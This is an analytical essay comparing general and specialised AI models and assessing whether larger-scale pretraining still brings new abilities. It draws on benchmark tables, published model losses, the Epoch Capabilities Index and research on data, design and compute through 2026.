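|---|---|---|
| Assigning scientific papers to one of 53 topics | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| Judging whether a chatbot refused a request | 87.0 | 80.4 |
| Classifying why an author revised a sentence | 66.7 | 84.3 |
| Labelling the role of each sentence in a legal judgment | 52.0 | 77.0 |
| Choosing among 352 relations between two things | 54.1 | 89.1 |
| Marking student essays | 20.6 | 69.1 |

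Jev matched or beat the paper's system on 12 of the 46 test sets. It did so on only four of the 38 sets for which the paper's system had trained on the paper's own labelled data, and on all eight of the others. Three competing models of the same type gave broadly similar results. The researchers deliberately chose mostly hard cases, so 12 in 46 may not be typical of all classification work.

The researchers attributed more than half of Jev's losses mainly to rules that the annotators followed but that aren't stated in the labels' names. In one set of hateful posts, for example, the label "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, while the annotators applied it to 150. Even a more capable model would need an explanation or examples to learn such unstated rules.

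Most of these studies share an unfairness, since the fine-tuned models had labelled examples and the prompted ones had none. Šuppa and Kopčan corrected this by giving several methods the same 500 labelled examples, plus some for validation. They measured how much of the gap between the unaided Jev and the paper's system each method closed:

| Use of the 500 examples | Median share of the gap closed |
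|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a small model such as RoBERTa | 59% |
| Improving Jev's questions and adjusting its probabilities | 72% |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, a general model with 27 billion parameters | 97% |

With equal data, better prompting did about as well as fine-tuning a small model, and fine-tuning a large general model did best. The small models' advantage in these tests therefore comes mostly from the labelled examples, and their size mainly saves money.

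Even that saving can be small. Lee and colleagues report that their fine-tuned RoBERTa cost only a fraction as much per comment as the best prompted model, but Jev costs only about 5 cents per 1,000 items. If having a person label one example costs 20 cents, 500 labels cost $100, enough for Jev to classify two million items. At such prices, accuracy is usually a better reason than cost to fine-tune a small classifier. A company that sends every item to one of the largest models would pay much more, and could still save a lot by switching.

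### Weather and proteins

General language models barely compete in some fields where the data aren't text, such as hurricane forecasting. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced an AI model that predicts the path and strength of tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes. In DeepMind's tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts were on average 140 kilometres closer to the storm's true position than those of a leading physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

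DeepMind trained the model on decades of reconstructed global weather and on records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. Language models train on text about hurricanes but not on a grid of winds, pressures and temperatures covering the whole planet, so a larger language model would still lack that data.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, is specialised in its architecture as well as its data. It learned from about 170,000 known structures. It compares each protein with related ones from other species, because parts of a protein that touch each other tend to change together as species evolve. Its network has components designed to keep the distances between points geometrically consistent. In a 2020 contest to predict unpublished protein structures, its median score was 92.4 out of 100. Scientists consider a score of about 90 comparable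 to a laboratory measurement.

These systems don't contradict Sutton's essay, which is about methods, because a system can apply a general method to specialised data. The hurricane model learned from data and outperformed older models that simulate the atmosphere using equations people wrote. Protein researchers have also moved towards more general designs. Meta's ESMFold (2022) used a language model with up to 15 billion parameters, trained on protein sequences much as GPT-3 was trained on text. It was faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate overall. AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped or simplified several of AlphaFold 2's special components.

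### What a fair test would hold equal

The distinction between general and specialised systems has blurred since 2020, because they now share most of their parts. BloombergGPT is unusual in that Bloomberg trained it from scratch, whereas Med-PaLM 2 started as PaLM 2 and o1-ioi as o1. Meanwhile, developers train general models heavily on code and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. A model such as o3 can do a wide range of tasks, but it has probably had more training in programming than any specialised system of 2020.

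Developers also combine general and specialised models. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) proposes a medical system in which a general model breaks a case into parts and combines the findings, specialised models interpret scans and physiological signals, and doctors take part in the decision. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a fine-tuned model based on RoBERTa sorted survey responses by topic and passed those it classified with low confidence to GPT-3.5. The combination scored 97.5%, at 4.4% of the cost of using GPT-3.5 for every response.

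What a fair test should hold equal depends on who wants to know. A hospital choosing between two finished products should give both the same cases and the same budget, and needn't care why one does better. A researcher who wants to know whether specialisation itself helps has to start from the same base model, with the same labelled examples, equal effort on the prompts, and the same tools and number of attempts. Few of the well-known comparisons come close:

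| Comparison | Same base model? | Same labelled examples? | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and BloombergGPT | No | Roughly, a few in the prompt | Overall strength of the model |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt and Med-PaLM 2 | No | Partly | Prompting method, number of calls to the model |
| o3 and o1-ioi | No | Not published | Amount of training, number of programs written |
| OpenEvidence and general models | Not published | Not published | Sources, length and style of answers |

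Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) ran a much stricter test in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They compared each of ten medical language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to the general model it was built from. The only difference within a pair was the further training on medical text. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, since a prompt that suits one may handicap the other, and checked whether each difference in performance could be due to chance.

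On questions about real clinical notes, with three examples in the prompt, the medical model did significantly better in 26.7% of comparisons and significantly worse in 56.7%. When Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models of each pair on the questions, the medical ones gained 1.6 points on tests of medical knowledge but showed no reliable gain on clinical notes. They also showed that using one fixed prompt for every model, without testing whether differences are due to chance, makes medical training look more useful than it is. The general models had probably already been trained on much of the same medical literature.

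These models are from 2023 and 2024, but a newer one fits the pattern. Baichuan-M3, a medical model with 235 billion parameters, was worse at following clinical guidelines than Qwen3, the general model it came from, according to *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026).

Training a model on the exact task helps more dependably than extra training in the field. "OpenTumorBoard" trained a small general model on recorded doctors' meetings and tested it on new ones. Its score for reaching the same conclusions as the doctors rose from 1.58 to 1.86 out of 5. That score is still poor, but the training closed half of the gap between the small model and a medical model nine times its size.

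## 2024 to 2026: whether pretraining at larger scale still brings new abilities

General models overtook many specialised systems while developers kept spending more on pretraining. By the end of 2024, several prominent people in AI thought this source of progress was running out. Evidence published since then partly supports that view for 2023 to 2025. But in 2026, the losses of new models began to fall quickly again.

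### The case for a plateau

The most concrete argument was about the supply of text. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing at their usual rate, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

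GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens are 0.1% of that stock, and the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3 8B are 5%. At 20 tokens per parameter, the whole stock would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take about 86,000 times GPT-3's compute. Developers who over-train their models would reach the limit with much less compute, because they use more text per unit of compute. The estimate of the stock leaves out private messages, video and text written by models.

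In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet. He expected AI progress to continue, and named AI agents, machine-written training data and more computation when a model answers as possible successors to pretraining. He also showed a graph of brain size against body size, on which human ancestors follow a different line from other mammals, to suggest that other kinds of scaling might exist.

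Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which seemed to confirm that pretraining was bringing less. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said that each half-step in the version number meant roughly ten times as much pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 had no reinforcement learning for long reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small model that did have such training:

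| Benchmark (%) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark in the table, but a much cheaper model easily beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics and programming. OpenAI charged 30 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from the API in July 2025.

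The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4.5 scores 137, seven to nine points more than the various versions of GPT-4o. But o1, released two months before GPT-4.5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before it, both score 142. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model, was therefore not the highest-scoring model available when it was released.

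The index also shows a slow period before that. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 kept the top score for about a year after March 2023, while the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. GPT-4o arrived 14 months after GPT-4 and scored less than three points higher. Anyone looking only at these models in mid-2024 had good reason to suspect a plateau.

### Reinforcement learning as a second source of gains

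OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, improved in a different way, through reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not published its full method, but this kind of training generally uses problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics questions and programming tasks with tests. The model's attempts tend to get longer during training because checking a result or trying another approach makes success more likely.

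OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition. The o1 model solved 74% with one attempt per problem, and 83% when its most common answer from 64 attempts was used. Its accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason.

Reinforcement learning still depends on pretraining, because it needs some successful attempts to reinforce. If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem that it solves once in 1,000 tries, the chance that any of them succeeds is only 1.6%, so the model will usually learn nothing from that problem. If better pretraining raises the success rate to 5%, the chance is 56%. A modest improvement in the pretrained model could therefore lead to a large one after reinforcement learning. Raschka adds a further stage, in which the software around a model lets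 it apply the knowledge that training has made accessible.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared openly available models before and after this training. The trained versions solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the original versions solved more when allowed a large number of attempts. The models were small, and the leading developers now use far more reinforcement learning, so the result may not apply to their models. Greater reliability is also a major gain in practice, since few users can make hundreds of attempts and recognise the right one.

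The new method coincided with faster progress. Epoch AI found that the top ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. But within a few months of each other, developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and computation per answer grew. Epoch AI therefore warns against treating "reasoning" as a single cause.

Progress did not speed up on one of the four measures in that analysis. That measure came from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. If so, the exception supports the view that reinforcement learning caused the faster progress on the other measures, and that its benefits don't extend to every task.

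In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist looked at the developers separately. OpenAI's models started gaining ECI points about twice as fast in 2024. Anthropic's showed no change that year, but sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Many people credited Anthropic's speedup to AI agents that help with AI research. nostalgebraist finds this odd, since nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's earlier speedup, when agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic may have started large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, each company sped up once for the same reason, and the overall rate of progress did not double twice.

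### The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published

Until late 2026, outsiders could not tell how much of this progress came from pretraining, because the leading developers kept their models' losses secret. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on 22 November. Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gave Anthropic's on 4 December. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper.

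Both men were looking for a way to pace AI development. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and that each company stop at a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough to go further.

OpenAI measured these losses on code from its own software:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
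| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Code is much more predictable than prose, so all the values are low. A 1,000-token file would compress to about 1,310 bits with GPT-4 and 1,100 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

The figures help explain why GPT-4.5 disappointed people. If Karpathy was right that it used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, the increase lowered the loss by less than 4%. The 2020 scaling laws predict an 11% reduction, although they describe web text, not code. But pretraining was still working, since GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scored higher on the ECI.

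OpenAI then made little use of that improvement for a year. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had almost the same loss as GPT-4, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A large improvement in pretraining began only with GPT-5.3.

METR, which tests what AI models can do, estimated how sharp this change was. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Because there are only 13 models, other fits range from four to ten times as fast. At the earlier rate, OpenAI would have taken more than six years to get from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

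Anthropic's figures are on a different scale:

| Anthropic model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased internal model | 0.225 |

The two companies tested their models on different data, so Anthropic's lower numbers don't mean that Claude is better at predicting text. Cotra and Denain think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat.

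METR found no matching speed-up in early 2026 in the ECI or in a similar index of its own, though one would be expected if loss were a complete measure of ability. In a research note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens as well as in how well they predict text, and both indices let models write at length. A model can therefore gain points by reasoning better while its loss stays the same, as OpenAI's models did in 2024 and 2025.

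If this hypothesis is right, OpenAI's index scores could keep rising at a steady rate while the main source of the gains moved from reasoning back to pretraining. METR describes such notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Alternatively, the benchmarks in the indices may have become too easy to measure the full improvement. Either way, loss has fallen seven times faster, but progress on benchmarks has not sped up nearly as much.

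### Whether abilities arrive at particular losses

Pachocki argues that models gain new abilities as their loss falls. His examples are in-context learning, which arrived with GPT-3, and more recently research mathematics, which arrived at a loss of about 0.76. He expects further abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. If OpenAI's loss kept falling at METR's newer rate, it would go from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months and to 0.68 in about six. Pachocki also thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms as early as 2027.

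The mathematical ability is certainly new. GPT-3 got about a tenth of five-digit additions and subtractions right. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month.

*OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* (Harvey, 2026) reports that by August, Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, had produced ten results on long-standing problems in geometry, cryptography, quantum computing and pure mathematics. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest set of problems.

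In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, with a computer-checked proof. The proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

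These results are good evidence that general models can do research mathematics, but weaker evidence that a loss of 0.76 made it possible. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to about 100 years of continuous work, so the computation used on the problem probably mattered a great deal. The models had also had much more reinforcement learning than o3. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to give the same later training and number of agents to two pretrained models, one with a loss of 0.90 and one with 0.76. It has not published such an experiment.

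In-context learning also fits the argument less well than it may seem to. GPT-3's smaller versions already benefited somewhat from examples in the prompt, and the benefit grew with size. GPT-3 also isn't among the 13 models in OpenAI's data, so there is no published figure for the loss on this code at which the ability appeared.

General models have improved as quickly at paid work as at mathematics. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

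A project counts only if the whole result is good enough, so the score probably rose more abruptly than the underlying skill, as GPT-3's arithmetic scores did. The index can't show how much of the gain came from pretraining, because Fable 5.2 also differs from the 2025 agents in its later training and surrounding software.

### Objections to using loss as the measure

Kaplan agrees that loss is useful to researchers, for example in forecasting how strong a model will be when its pretraining ends. His main objection is that it misses everything that reinforcement learning adds. He compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

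| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, yet the losses of GPT-4o and o3 are practically equal. Similarly, the score rose from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with hardly any change in loss.

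The last row of the table supports Pachocki's side too. Without reinforcement learning for reasoning, GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, so better pretraining brought a substantial improvement. Reinforcement learning added about twice as many points and was probably much cheaper, which would explain why OpenAI concentrated on it in 2025.

Kaplan's comparison uses a handful of models from two companies. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measures the same effect in 19 openly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Its formula predicts a model's ECI score from the model's release date and the loss of its pretrained version, and accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that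 progress would have continued even if the loss had stopped falling.

The margin of error on the estimate of half runs from 35% to 75%. Release date also stands in for everything that improved over time, including reinforcement learning, better instructions and longer answers, so the result can't be attributed to any one of them. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models. It is also unclear what would happen if companies limited their losses, since they would then put more effort into the remaining methods. Kaplan makes the same point about incentives, and notes that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems.

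Other objections are about the measurement itself. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer before GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how much text each token holds. If a model's total loss on a file is 108, a tokenizer that splits the file into 120 tokens gives a loss of 0.90. One that splits it into 100 longer tokens gives 1.08, although the model predicts the file equally well. An uncorrected change could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it couldn't by itself explain a break in February 2026, almost two years later.

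The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text. Ord also objects that the text is code. Recent models train on more code than older ones, so their loss on code could fall sharply without similar improvement in other areas.

Ivanov's data weaken the objection about code, at least for open models. He measured loss on code, web text and a mix of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The three measures were closely related, and his main result hardly depended on which he used. Anthropic's losses are also evidence against an artefact, because they seem to have fallen faster in 2026 on different data. But neither source confirms the sevenfold figure, which depends on a few OpenAI models and one small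 test set.

Loss can also rank two models in the wrong order. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a preprint from January 2026, argues on mathematical grounds that perplexity can be a poor guide to choosing between models, because it depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Take two models that answer yes-or-no questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 80% | 85% |
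| Probability given to its chosen answer | 70% | 99% |
| Loss | 0.53 | 0.70 |

Model B is right more often but has the higher loss, because it is almost certain of its answers even when they are wrong. Loss can therefore rank two models in the wrong order when they are close. This is less likely to explain a steady fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76, especially when the models with lower losses have also done better on many other tasks.

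Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, raised a more basic problem. In a remark reprinted in Don't Worry About the Vase, he said nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss. Branwen had admitted much the same in 2020. Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't solve this problem, because it gives a range of losses but no abilities. The argument would look just as convincing afterwards if research mathematics had arrived at a loss of 0.80 or 0.70 instead.

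### How much of the gain comes from scale

Falling loss shows that pretraining is improving, but not that larger training runs are the reason, because better data or a better model design can also lower the loss. OpenAI plotted its losses against time. Raschka, who takes the figures as proof that pretraining has not plateaued, would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, but neither company has published the compute for each model.

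Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that most of the Claude models of 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That limit is about 320 times the training compute of GPT-3, but only about five times outside estimates for GPT-4, a model from 2023.

The 2020 scaling laws paper, which McCandlish co-wrote, gives a rough way to check whether more compute could explain the fall in Anthropic's loss from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. With the paper's exponent for compute, that fall would take 26 times as much compute, or more if part of the loss is unavoidable. If compute alone explains the fall and Fable 5.2 used under 10²⁶ operations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have used less than 4 × 10²⁴. That is under a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4, a much weaker model released almost two years earlier. It seems more likely that better data and methods explain a large part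 of the fall, although Fable 5.2 may have used 10²⁶ operations or more, and the exponent may not suit Anthropic's test data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure such improvements directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text typical of that year. The recipes range from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's and cover the architecture, optimiser and training settings. The text ranges from about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit to far larger collections of pages that a trained classifier selected as the most useful. They then trained small models with different combinations of old and new recipes and text.

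They compared the models' average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses would have been misleading for models trained on such different text. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, replacing the 2019 text with the newer text raised scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute would have, and the newer recipes raised them as much as 3.7 times the compute. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they were equivalent to using about 44 times as much compute.

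If anything similar holds for large models, a developer could have made great progress between 2019 and 2025 without a larger computing budget. But 10¹⁹ operations is one ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and there are good reasons to expect different results at the larger scale. Mediocre or useless training text harms a large model less than a small one, because the large model has more capacity.

The experiment probably also understates the value of better model designs, such as mixture-of-experts layers and more efficient forms of attention. Patel and Han think this research mainly helped by making very large training runs possible, because it kept them from becoming unstable, running out of memory or becoming too slow. A test on small models can't detect that benefit, because small models never had those problems. Data and design can thus raise efficiency and also make more compute usable, so it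 is hard to attribute a fixed share of the progress to data, design or compute.

Because the supply of text is limited, a developer who trains on only the best pages has to repeat them many times. Patel and Han cite evidence that dozens of repetitions work less well than using more text of lower average quality. The problem is worse for the leading developers, who over-train some models on up to 100 times as much text as Hoffmann's rule recommends.

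Text written by models could extend the supply, and the leading developers already use it widely. Patel and Han did not test how well it works. They have no particular reason to think it will fail, but if its benefits are small, the main source of the gains they measured would run out.
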